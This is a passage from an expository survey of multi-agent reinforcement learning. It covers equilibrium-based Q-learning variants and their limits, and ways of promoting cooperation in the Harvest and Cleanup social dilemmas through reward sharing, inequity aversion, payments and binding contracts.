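Minimax-Q has barely any advantage in the first two columns, and a Q-learner even has the best score against the hand-written program, because it happened to learn a perfect defence against that program. In the last column, however, neither Q-learner could score at all against an opponent trained to beat it. A fully learned minimax policy should at least break even against any opponent, so minimax-Q's scores of 35 and 37.5 in that column show that a million steps were not enough.

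The guarantee comes with more cautious play, because minimax-Q prepares for an ideal opponent and doesn't learn to exploit a weak one. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the Q-learner that had trained on this opponent completed 11,300 games, while the minimax-Q learner with the same training completed only 6,500. Both won nearly all their games.

Littman couldn't prove at first that minimax-Q converged, but he and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that it does in every zero-sum game, under the usual conditions on exploration and step size. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* (2019), Littman also recalls an objection to the experiment. If the soccer players had kept learning instead of being frozen, a player could have changed its habits when they became exploitable, and might not have needed a random policy. He replies that it is still reasonable to want training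 to produce a finished policy that is hard to exploit.

### Nash-Q and the problem of several equilibria

Most conflicts aren't zero-sum. Two robots that want to cross the same room both want to avoid a collision, but minimax-Q would make each plan as if the other wanted to block it. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Wellman, 1998) therefore extended it to general-sum games, in which the agents' rewards can have any relation to each other.

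Their algorithm, Nash-Q, treats the agents' Q-values in the next state as the payoffs of a one-shot game. It finds a Nash equilibrium of that game and sets $V_i(s')$ to agent *i*'s payoff at that equilibrium. To do this, each agent must observe the others' actions and rewards and keep a copy of their Q-values as well as its own.

Nash-Q's convergence proof requires every such game that comes up during learning to have either a joint action that is best for every agent or a saddle point, which is an equilibrium where no agent is hurt if another deviates. Shoham and colleagues call these conditions quite restrictive. They must hold throughout training, while the Q-values are still only partly learned, and a designer can hardly check them beforehand. Natural examples are rare outside zero-sum games and teams with a shared reward.

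*Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) tested the algorithm on two games that break these conditions. In both, two agents start in the bottom corners of a 3-by-3 grid, earn 100 for reaching a goal and lose 1 if they collide. In the first game, each agent has to reach the opposite top corner. Many pairs of shortest paths avoid a collision, but all of them give the agents the same values, and Nash-Q always converged in this game.

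In the second game, both agents head for the middle square of the top row. Each can go through the middle of the bottom row, but they collide if both try it. Each can also go straight up through a barrier, which lets an agent pass only half the time. In one equilibrium, the first agent takes the middle route and the second tries the barrier. The first is certain to earn 100 (before discounting), while the second has a one-in-two chance of arriving in time, so its expected reward is 50. Another equilibrium reverses the roles, and in a third the agents randomise. Nash-Q sometimes failed to converge in this game.

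The agents did better with Nash-Q than with ordinary Q-learning, even when only one of them used it. But finding an equilibrium does little to resolve the conflict in the second game. If each agent bases its calculations on the equilibrium that favours it, both take the middle and collide. If they agree on an equilibrium in which neither randomises, one gets twice as much as the other only because the algorithm happened to select that equilibrium. Hu and Wellman had warned in 1998 that games with several equilibria would need further techniques.

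### Friend-or-foe Q

Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, avoided the choice between equilibria by telling each learner in advance how to treat the others. A learner that faces a friend values the next state by the highest Q-value of any joint action, as if the friend will do whatever suits the learner best. A learner that faces a foe uses the minimax value. With two agents, the rules are

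$$\text{friend: } V_1(s)=\max_{a_1,a_2} Q_1(s,a_1,a_2) \qquad \text{foe: } V_1(s)=\max_{\pi}\min_{a_2}\sum_{a_1}\pi(a_1)\,Q_1(s,a_1,a_2)$$

A learner needs only its own Q-values for this, and they always converge. They converge to equilibrium values only if the label fits the game, meaning that some joint action is best for everyone or a saddle point exists.

The second grid game fits neither the friend nor the foe label. Two friend learners both head for the middle, each expecting the other to keep out of the way, so they collide and try again. A foe learner expects the other player to work against it, so it may hold back from a goal that nobody intends to block.

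An agent can't always tell from its own rewards alone whether another player's interests conflict with its own. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) gives an example with two players who have two actions each. The first player gets 0.3 or 1 from one action and 0 or 0.7 from the other, depending on what the second player does. The same payoffs occur in a game where the second player's interests are opposed to the first's, in one where they are identical, and in one where they partly conflict.

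### Correlated-Q and the game of Chicken

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall published correlated-Q in 2003. It replaces the Nash equilibrium with a correlated equilibrium, in which agents coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. The signal is a joint action drawn at random, and each agent sees only its own part. The result is an equilibrium if no agent gains by ignoring its part while the others follow theirs.

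The game of Chicken shows what the signal adds. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can yield or dare.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has two equilibria without randomness, in which one driver dares and the other yields. It also has one in which each driver independently yields with probability 2/3. Against a driver who does this, yielding gives an average reward of 6 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 4.67, and daring gives the same average, 7 × 2/3. Both drivers dare, and the cars crash, one time in nine.

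A signal can rule out the crash. Suppose it tells both drivers to yield half the time, and tells one to dare and the other to yield the rest of the time, with equal chances for each. A driver whose instruction is to yield knows that the other will yield with probability 2/3. Yielding and daring then both bring about 4.67, so the driver has no reason to disobey. A driver whose instruction is to dare knows that the other will yield, so obeying brings 7 instead of 6. On average, each driver gets

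$$\tfrac12\cdot 6+\tfrac14\cdot 2+\tfrac14\cdot 7 = 5.25$$

No other correlated equilibrium gives both drivers a higher payoff, because if the signal told them both to yield any more often, a driver told to yield would do better to dare. In a one-shot game, linear programming can also find correlated equilibria quickly, while nobody knows a fast general method for finding Nash equilibria.

A game usually has even more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria, so the designer has to choose a rule for selecting one. Greenwald and Hall tried four such rules.

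| Rule | What it maximises | Result in Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | the sum of the payoffs | 5.25 each |
| Egalitarian | the smaller payoff | 5.25 each |
| Republican | the larger payoff | 7 for one driver, 2 for the other |
| Libertarian | each agent's own payoff, separately | 0 each |

Under the libertarian rule, each agent finds its own favourite equilibrium and plays its part in it. Each driver favours the equilibrium in which it dares and the other yields, so both dare.

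The other three rules compare one agent's payoff with another's, so they depend on the units of the rewards. Multiplying the second driver's payoffs by ten leaves the set of correlated equilibria unchanged, because it doesn't change either driver's reasons to obey. But the utilitarian rule now has the first driver always yield, for a total of 2 + 70, while the egalitarian rule has the first driver always dare, which raises the smaller payoff to its maximum of 7. Correlated-Q therefore needs comparable rewards to be fair, as does an arbitrator that adds up Q-values in a single body.

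In Greenwald and Hall's version of the soccer game, correlated-Q converged to the same values as minimax-Q, while ordinary Q-learning never converged. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved that some variants converge to an equilibrium, but only in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have a common interest. For other games they had only experimental evidence. Shoham and colleagues also object on practical grounds that agents need a signal, such as a traffic light, to follow a correlated equilibrium. The agents may not have one, and computing the equilibrium doesn't provide it.

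### When Q-values leave out the answer

Better mathematics alone could not supply the missing proofs. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman's *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (2005) showed that in some games, even perfect Q-values don't contain enough information to recover a stationary equilibrium, in which each agent's policy depends only on the current state.

Their proof uses very small games. Two players take turns, and the one whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other. Suppose the rewards are these and γ is 0.75:

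| | First player gets | Second player gets |
|---|---|---|
| First player keeps | 1 | 0 |
| First player sends | 0 | 3 |
| Second player keeps | 3 | 1 |
| Second player sends | 0 | 0 |

If the second player always keeps the turn, the first should send it and collect 3 at every later step. But if the first always sends the turn, the second should send it back so that it can collect 3 repeatedly. The first player then gets nothing, so it should keep the turn. If the first always keeps the turn, the second should also keep any turn it gets, which is the case at the start of this paragraph.

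In the only stationary equilibrium, the first player sends with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 5/12. Keeping and sending then both have a Q-value of 4 for whichever player has the turn, so the first player can't work out the 2/3 from its own Q-values. It has to send with that probability to keep the second player indifferent between keeping and sending at its own turn, which is a different state.

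The second player's Q-values don't determine the equilibrium either. Suppose the second player gets a reward of 0.25 instead of 0 whenever the first player keeps the turn and whenever the second player sends it. Both players' Q-values stay the same, but the first player's equilibrium probability of sending falls from 2/3 to 1/2. No rule based only on Q-values can therefore give the right probability in both games. This applies to both Nash-Q and correlated-Q, whichever equilibrium they select.

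Zinkevich and colleagues proposed a different target, the cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents repeat a fixed sequence of policies and none of them gains by departing from it at any point. Value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the values of all states from known rewards and transition probabilities, finds such cycles in these turn-taking games. It also found them in nearly all of the random games that the researchers generated. But the agents have to keep track of where they are in the cycle.

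### How much computation and experience an equilibrium takes

Later work showed that stationary equilibria are hard to find by any method. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even approximately and with only two players who take turns. Coarse correlated equilibria are an even weaker kind, in which an agent has to decide whether to obey the signal before it hears its instruction. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a one-shot game is one of the hardest. If the hardest problems in PPAD have no fast method, as most computer scientists believe, no learning algorithm can quickly find stationary equilibria in all Markov games.

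The proof doesn't cover policies that change over time, and Daskalakis and colleagues gave an efficient method for learning an equilibrium in such policies. V-learning also avoids the difficulty. Bai, Jin and Yu introduced it for two-player zero-sum games in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), and several groups extended it to general-sum games in 2021.

V-learning does not need a joint-action table. With ten agents and five actions each, that table has 5¹⁰ entries for every state, or almost ten million. In V-learning, each agent stores only one value for each state and a probability for each of its own actions there. After each step, it treats the reward plus the value of the next state as the payoff of the action it took, and adjusts the probabilities with a rule designed to work even if an opponent chooses the payoffs. The experience needed grows with the number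 of actions one agent has, rather than the number of joint actions. In general-sum games, the agents learn a correlated equilibrium or a coarse correlated equilibrium. To play it, they need shared random numbers and must remember more than the current state.

Zero-sum games remain much better understood. Some learning rules now converge in these games even though neither agent observes the other's actions or rewards, or even knows that the other exists. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) shows that agents learning independently from their own payoffs reach an equilibrium in zero-sum games and in games where all agents have identical interests. Each agent has a fast component that estimates immediate rewards and transitions and a slow one that estimates long-term values. Greenwald and colleagues could prove convergence in the same two classes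 of games in 2005, but their agents needed far more information.

### What problem does an equilibrium solve?

Shoham, Powers and Grenager asked, "If (e.g.,) Nash-Q is the answer, what is the question?" They thought the trouble with general-sum games arose because researchers had never said what problem their algorithms were supposed to solve.

A minimax policy guarantees an agent at least a certain payoff whatever the others do, so the agent has a reason to follow it. A Nash equilibrium doesn't settle how an agent should act, because its policy is good only if the other agents play their parts in the same equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the agents need an outside authority to coordinate them, and then it is unclear why they should have to learn to coordinate at all. Nash-Q also looks for an equilibrium in each state separately, and Shoham and colleagues didn't see why these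 separate equilibria should matter to agents playing one long game.

They thought that a researcher could sensibly ask any of four questions:

- How do people learn when others around them are learning too?
- How can a designer who controls all the agents get them to find a good joint policy?
- Which learning algorithms are in equilibrium with each other, so that nobody gains by switching to another one?
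- What is the best way for one agent to learn, given the kinds of agents it will meet?

Minimax-Q answers the last question for zero-sum games, and independent learners with a shared reward help answer the designer's question. Nash-Q and its successors answer none of the four. Shoham and colleagues preferred the last question and pointed to a competition between automated trading programs. The teams thought about their rivals, but their programs mostly predicted prices, treating them as outside events, and computed no Nash equilibria.

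Their preferred question can have unpleasant answers. In repeated Chicken, an agent facing a learner that adapts to its behaviour does best by daring every round. The learner learns to yield and gets 2 per round, while the agent that dares gets 7. This outcome is a Pareto-efficient equilibrium of the one-round game.

Shoham et al. (2007) expanded the argument in a journal article, and several replies appeared in the same issue. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, answered that game theory covers only part of multi-agent learning, and that how to make agents learn in complex domains was still an open question. He accepted the criticism of equilibrium more than he rebutted it. Littman nearly conceded the point in his retrospective, writing that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

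Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, had already studied learning algorithms that are in equilibrium with each other. They require that an agent that abandons its prescribed algorithm stop gaining from the change within a reasonable time, and that agents who keep to theirs reach a desired payoff just as quickly. They proved that such algorithms exist for repeated games in which every agent observes the others' actions and payoffs. When agents observe less, such algorithms don't always exist. This kind of equilibrium is useful to a company that deploys a negotiating program and wants to know whether its rivals could profit by deploying a different one.

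Crandall and Goodrich asked how one agent can best learn, and replaced equilibrium with three tests. An agent should never average less than its minimax guarantee, it should coordinate with others when their interests agree, and it should reach a good compromise when they don't. They measured a compromise against the outcome with the largest Nash product, using each agent's minimax guarantee as its no-agreement payoff. In Chicken, both drivers reach that outcome by yielding every time, and each gets 6. Either driver could get 7 by daring, so this isn't an equilibrium of a single round, but the threat of later retaliation can make it one when the game repeats.

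By their assessment, minimax-Q passes only the first test when it plays against copies of itself, friend-or-foe Q passes the first two if it is told what kind of game it is playing, and Nash-Q passes none. Their algorithm, M-Qubed, uses Sarsa to learn from the recent history of play. It starts with optimistic values and moves towards its minimax policy if compromise fails. They proved that it meets the guarantee, and when two copies played each other in experiments, their average payoffs approached those of the Nash-product outcome in many games. M-Qubed also did well in tournaments among 17 learning algorithms. These were all repeated games with a single state, so the results don't show that M-Qubed would work even on a small grid.

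Agents that don't reach an equilibrium may even be better off. In a social dilemma, each agent gains by defecting whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium of a single round is for everyone to defect, which leaves them all worse off than cooperating would. Kimbrough and Lu (2003), in *Simple Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that plain Q-learners can settle on Pareto-efficient outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria.

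## Shared resources: changed rewards, payments and contracts in Harvest and Cleanup

Since 2017, researchers have used two small video games, Harvest and Cleanup, to study social dilemmas in which harm builds up slowly. Overfishing is one example, because no single catch ruins a fishery and the damage appears only after many seasons. In the dilemmas that game theorists write as payoff tables, by contrast, an agent cooperates or defects with a single move. Agents that learn only from their own rewards do badly in both Harvest and Cleanup. Researchers have tried changing the agents' reward functions, letting the agents pay each other, and letting them sign binding contracts.

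### Apples and a dirty river

In Harvest, agents move around a grid and get 1 point for every apple they pick. An apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, set the chance of regrowth per step at 5% for a spot with at least three apples close by, 2% with two and 0.5% with one. At these rates, an apple takes an average of 20 steps to grow back in a dense patch and 200 steps beside a single remaining apple. A group that picks every apple early in the 1,000-step episode earns nothing more.

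In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a river some distance away. Waste keeps appearing in the river and slows the apples' growth, which stops once waste covers 40% of the river. Agents can clear the waste, but they have to leave the orchard to do it and get no points for it. Each episode starts with the river just past that limit, so agents can't earn points until some of the waste is cleared.

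Cooperating means holding back in Harvest and contributing in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are social dilemmas by controlling how many agents cooperated. In Harvest, they prevented some agents from picking apples in sparse areas, which forced those agents to hold back. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which forced those agents to free-ride. They then compared the payoffs of cooperating and defecting for different numbers of cooperators.

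### What agents learn from their own rewards

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained a group of deep Q-learners in Harvest, each on its own apples. The agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps. A hit neither earned nor cost any points directly. The researchers described the group's behaviour with four measures:

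- Efficiency is the group's total reward per step.
- Equality comes from the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It is 1 if all agents earn the same and 1/*N* if one of *N* agents earns everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which the agents collect their apples, so it falls if they strip the map early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out.

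For about the first 900 episodes, the agents picked the apples they came across and learned not to use the beam, because it brought them no benefit. Apples stayed plentiful until the agents became too good at picking them. At the worst point, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random.

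From about episode 1,500, efficiency recovered and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned to shoot each other, which left fewer agents picking at any time, rather than to restrain their own harvesting. *Gossip Agents* (2026) calls this sustainability through the exclusion of competitors. With the beam disabled, the agents learned to harvest much less sustainably.

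When only one of twelve agents had the beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there without exhausting the apples. In effect, it turned part of the commons into private property, and it collected more apples than the others. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could keep each other out.

Whether agents preserve the apples also depends on the size of the group. In experiments with one to seven agents in a similar game, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* found that groups of two to four maintained the apples, but groups of five to seven stripped the map. An agent keeps the whole apple it picks but shares the loss from slower regrowth with everyone else, so its share of that loss is smaller in a larger group.

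### How much reward must agents share?

One way to make an agent care about this cost is to give it a stake in the others' rewards. Suppose two agents play a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now let each agent keep a share *s* of its own reward and receive the remaining share, 1 − *s*, of the other's. An agent's payoffs become:

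| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 5(1 − *s*) |
| Agent defects | 5*s* | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 > 5*s*, so *s* must be below 0.6. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 5(1 − *s*) > 1, so *s* must be below 0.8. Cooperation is therefore dominant (better whatever the other agent does) when *s* is below 0.6.

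Sharing less changes the dilemma without resolving it. At *s* = 0.7, a lone defector gets 3.5 and the agent it exploits gets 1.5. Each agent now does better by defecting if the other cooperates and by cooperating if the other defects, so they are playing Chicken.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, extend this calculation to *n* agents. If each agent divides what it gives away equally among the others, agent *i* ends up with

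$$r'_i = s\,r_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

At *s* = 1/*n*, every agent receives an equal part of the total, so all agents have the same objective. Willis and colleagues look for the largest *s* that still makes cooperation dominant. In their prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other 3 by cooperating, so this threshold is 3/4. In larger groups, where a cooperator's 3 is split evenly among the other agents, the threshold falls to 3/(*n* + 2), which is 3/5 for three agents and 1/4 for ten.

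Nobody can calculate the threshold for Harvest or Cleanup analytically, so *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* estimates it by training selfish agents and then gradually lowering the share of reward each keeps until they do as well as agents with a common reward. In one of its seven-agent games, the group's average total reward was 295 when each agent kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. Further sharing brought no improvement. An agent that keeps 29% receives about 12% of each other agent's reward, so an apple it collects is still worth about two and a half times as much to it as an apple another agent collects.

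These methods all add one agent's reward to another's, so the rewards must be comparable. Willis and colleagues describe this requirement as a common currency that every agent values equally.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues changed the reward functions in a different way, using a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed to explain people's dislike of unequal outcomes:

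$$U_i = r_i-\frac{1}{N-1}\Big[\alpha_i\sum_{j:\,r_j>r_i}(r_j-r_i)+\beta_i\sum_{j:\,r_j<r_i}(r_i-r_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the agent's own reward. The first sum penalizes the agent for every other agent that is ahead of it, and the second for every agent that is behind. Hughes and colleagues compare these penalties to envy and guilt. The weights α and β set the strength of the penalties, and dividing by *N* − 1 averages them over the other agents.

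Agents pick apples at different moments, so a comparison of their rewards at a single step would nearly always show inequality. Hughes and colleagues therefore use a running total inside the two sums, in which older rewards gradually fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here γ is the discount factor and λ is a setting that controls how fast the running total decays. Every agent can see all the agents' running totals.

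The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. If one of five agents has a running total of 6 and the others have 2 each, envy subtracts 5/4 × 4 = 5 points per step from each of the others' rewards, while guilt subtracts only 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 from the leader's.

In these versions of the games, an agent can also fine another. The fine costs 1 point to impose and takes 50 points from the target. Guilt and envy turned out to help in different games:

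| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | large improvement, with two of the five agents cleaning regularly | small improvement when all five agents have it |
| Envy | no improvement | large improvement, even with one envious agent |

In Cleanup, a guilty agent can quickly reduce its guilt by clearing waste, which gives the others more apples to pick. In Harvest, guilt guides behaviour less reliably because it changes with the arrangement of apples. Envy works there because an envious agent immediately fines anyone who picks too fast. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. The agents seem to cooperate because the formula gives them an early signal of damage that would otherwise take too long to affect their rewards.

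Envy helped the group in Harvest pick more apples, but the group lost a huge amount of reward to fines. In a simpler game, an envious agent pressed a button that removed a richer agent's uneaten apples, even though it gained no apples itself.

### Choosing a preferred split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how a person likes to divide rewards with others. People with a competitive orientation want to be as far ahead as possible, while those with a prosocial one want the group to do well, as *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains. McKee and colleagues express the current split as an angle:

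$$\theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{agent's own reward}}\right)$$

If the agent and the others all get 3, the angle is 45°. If the agent gets 3 and the others average 1, it is about 18°. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and learns from

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta\big|$$

where *w* sets how much the target matters. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those with 45° prosocial and those with 90° altruistic. An agent with a target of 0° isn't quite indifferent to the others, because the formula penalises it whenever they earn something.

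They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each game. The table gives the average total reward per game.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest with separate patches | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The prosocial agents earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Part of the reason may be that a target of 45° rewards an equal split, and agents that all have no apples are already equal. The altruists did much better, but a few of them collected most of the rewards. The varied population earned over three times as much as the altruists, even though McKee and colleagues had chosen the value of *w* that worked best for altruists. That choice also makes the low scores of the other uniform populations less informative.

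*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents a built-in preference that combines altruism with fairness, and applies it to an agent's returns rather than to its reward at each step. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) studies a fair objective in Cleanup at several levels of altruism.

A designer who controls every agent can give them all these preferences. But if the agents belong to different owners, each owner would do better to leave guilt out, since its agent could then pick apples while the guilty ones clean. Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", because guilt works in Cleanup only if a large part of the group has it. An owner also has little reason to supply the envious agent in Harvest, since that agent gives up reward to fine others and everyone benefits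 from the fines.

### Paying other agents

A selfish agent may pay others for help that is worth more to it than the payment. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game called Escape Room. In the two-agent version, an agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but it can leave only while the other agent is pulling a lever. Pulling the lever carries a penalty of 1, so neither agent wants to do it. If one pays the other 2 to pull it, the payer ends up with 8 and the other with 1.

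Ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble discovering this. A payment costs the giver something at once, but the recipient changes its behaviour only after many rounds of learning, usually spread over several episodes. Yang and colleagues therefore designed an agent, LIO, that takes the recipient's learning into account:

1. The agents play an episode, and each adds the payments it receives to its own reward.
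2. Each recipient updates its policy.
3. The agents play another episode with the new policies.
4. Each giver calculates how different payments would have changed the recipients' updates, and through them its own reward. It then adjusts its payments.

In the last step, the giver maximises its own reward from the environment minus α times the payments it made. The calculation requires a model of how the other agents learn. A version that estimates their policies from their behaviour also solved Escape Room, though more slowly.

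LIO agents came close to the best possible total, which is 9 with two agents and 8 in the three-agent version, where two have to pull the lever. Independent learners had negative totals. When Yang and colleagues gave ordinary learners an extra action for making payments, the results varied widely between runs. In a small version of Cleanup, one LIO agent became the cleaner, while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Together they earned almost as much as two agents under a central controller, and more than agents using Hughes and colleagues' formula.

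The payments could become less accurate during training. At several points, the apple picker paid much more for successful cleaning than for shots that missed the waste. Later, when its partner cleaned reliably, the apple picker also began to pay for misses. Yang and colleagues suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its partner no longer missed.

They prove that two LIO agents learn to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When they paired one with an ordinary learner, however, the LIO agent paid the other to cooperate and defected itself. This can be profitable in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. Suppose the first agent commits to giving the second 30% of its reward and then defects. The second gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 if it cooperates and 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3 if it defects, so it cooperates. The first keeps 3.5, which is more than the 3 it would get if both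 cooperated. Compared with mutual defection, where each would get 1, the second agent gains 0.5 and the first gains 2.5.

A recipient can't refuse LIO's payments, and Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using them to exploit others. The payments can also create new reward, because the recipient gets the full amount while the giver loses α times that amount, and α can be less than 1.

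### Gifts and promises

Gifting is a simpler method in which an agent can give away some of its reward at any step. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) found in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* that it led selfish learners to the better equilibrium more often in risky coordination games, where an agent already does best by cooperating if the others cooperate. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by defecting even if the other cooperates, and a gift doesn't oblige the recipient to do anything in return. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) point out in *Get It in Writing* that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

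*CoopEval* (2026) cites a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that promising payments in advance doesn't bring about cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each agent makes its promise alone. To cooperate, the agents have to commit themselves jointly.

Willis and colleagues propose a single joint commitment before the game starts, in which each agent promises fixed shares of its future reward to particular others. This can let agents keep much more of their reward than sharing equally with everyone would. Suppose ten agents stand in a circle, and each one's cooperation is worth 3 to its neighbour on one side and nothing to anyone else. With equal sharing, an agent can keep at most 1/4 of its reward. If it shares only with the agent whose help it receives, it can keep 3/4, however large the circle is. Targeted sharing has no such advantage when every agent affects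 every other equally.

A linear program finds the shares that transfer the least reward while ensuring that no agent would gain by defecting, whatever the others do. With *n* agents, this requires $n\,2^{n-1}$ checks, or 5,120 for ten agents, so this exact method is practical only for fairly small games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents would sign the contract if refusing meant that both defect. Willis and colleagues concede that in Chicken the decision depends on what an agent expects the other to do. An agent that thinks the other will give way anyway expects 4 from defecting and only 3 from signing.

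In larger groups, an agent may gain by letting the others sign a reward-sharing agreement without it. In the three-agent version of Willis and colleagues' dilemma, an agent earns 1 by defecting, or gives 1.5 to each of the others by cooperating. If two agents agree to share their rewards equally with each other, both will cooperate and get 1.5 each, instead of the 1 they would get if nobody cooperated. The third agent defects and gets 4, whereas it would have got 3 if it had signed too. To prevent this, the agreement has to take effect only if everyone signs.

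### Binding contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues add such an agreement to the start of a Markov game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies who pays whom in each state and for each combination of actions. It can also include a fee on signing. The payments always add up to zero.
2. Every agent accepts or rejects it. A single rejection is enough to cancel it, and the original game begins.
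3. If everyone accepts, the game begins with the payments added to the agents' rewards.

The agents can still take any action they like, but some actions earn them less. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose a contract makes a defector pay 2.5 to a cooperator, and the payments cancel out if both defect. A lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2.5, and the cooperator's rises from 0 to 2.5. Cooperating is now better whether the other agent cooperates (3 against 2.5) or defects (2.5 against 1). Without the contract, both agents would defect and get 1 instead of 3, so both have a reason to sign.

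Contracts in earlier work committed agents to specific actions. Christoffersen and colleagues argue that no selfish agent would agree to clean the river under such a contract, since cleaning itself earns it no reward. If the contract also pays the agent for cleaning, it may well agree.

They prove that, if the agents observe the full state and can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the sum of the agents' returns. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent would gain by departing from its policy in any state, which rules out empty threats. Nash-Q's problem of choosing between good and bad equilibria therefore doesn't arise, at least for total reward.

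The proof starts from the fact that the other agents won't accept less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can get at most the best possible total minus that amount. The proposer can reach this maximum with a contract that punishes any departure from the best joint policy and collects the gains through a signing fee. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best total is 6 and the other agent would get 1 without a contract. The proposer can therefore demand a fee of 2 in addition to the fine for defecting, which leaves it with 5 and the other agent with 1. The Nash product would be highest if each got 3.

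The theorem thus guarantees an efficient outcome in which one agent takes the whole gain. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers to make the result fairer, though this may reduce total reward. The guarantee can fail when several agents make proposals, because an agent may use one contract to strengthen its position before the next proposal.

Contracts also need a way to identify which agent deviated from the best joint policy. A contract can depend on states alone if the next state always reveals this, but otherwise it has to depend on every agent's actions. The theorem assumes that payments are enforced, and Willis and colleagues list courts and self-executing computer code among the possible ways to enforce them.

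### Contracts in the two games

In their experiments, Christoffersen and colleagues fixed the form of each contract and left the agents to agree on one number. In Cleanup, the other agents jointly paid an agent up to 0.2 points for each piece of waste it cleared. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby paid the other agents a fine of up to 10 points.

Standard training worked well in simple games but did worse in Cleanup with four or eight agents. The agents had to learn at the same time how to behave under a contract and which contracts to propose, so their early judgements about contracts were unreliable. A two-stage method, MOCA, first trains the agents under random contracts, then freezes their behaviour in the game and trains them to propose and accept contracts.

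Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight agents in Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game where cars can let an ambulance pass. MOCA earned higher total rewards than separate training or gifting in every case except Harvest with two agents, where separate training did best because the agents had so much room that they hardly faced a dilemma. MOCA also did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise the total.

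The central controller has to choose from all combinations of the agents' actions, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. It often did worse than MOCA for this reason, so its performance isn't an upper limit, and matching it doesn't show that the agents found the best joint policy.

The experiments are also a weak test of whether every agent would sign a contract. To help the agents explore different contracts, MOCA counted the votes of at most two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, it ignored most of the votes in each decision, although the theorem assumes that every agent has a veto.

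### Language models in the commons

Language models can write contracts, which may reduce the need for a designer to choose the contracts' form. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a bargaining test in which self-interested language-model agents negotiate agreements ranging from ordinary language to more formal terms. In *CoopEval*, each agent drafts a contract and the group chooses one by approval voting, so no single agent decides which contracts the others can accept.

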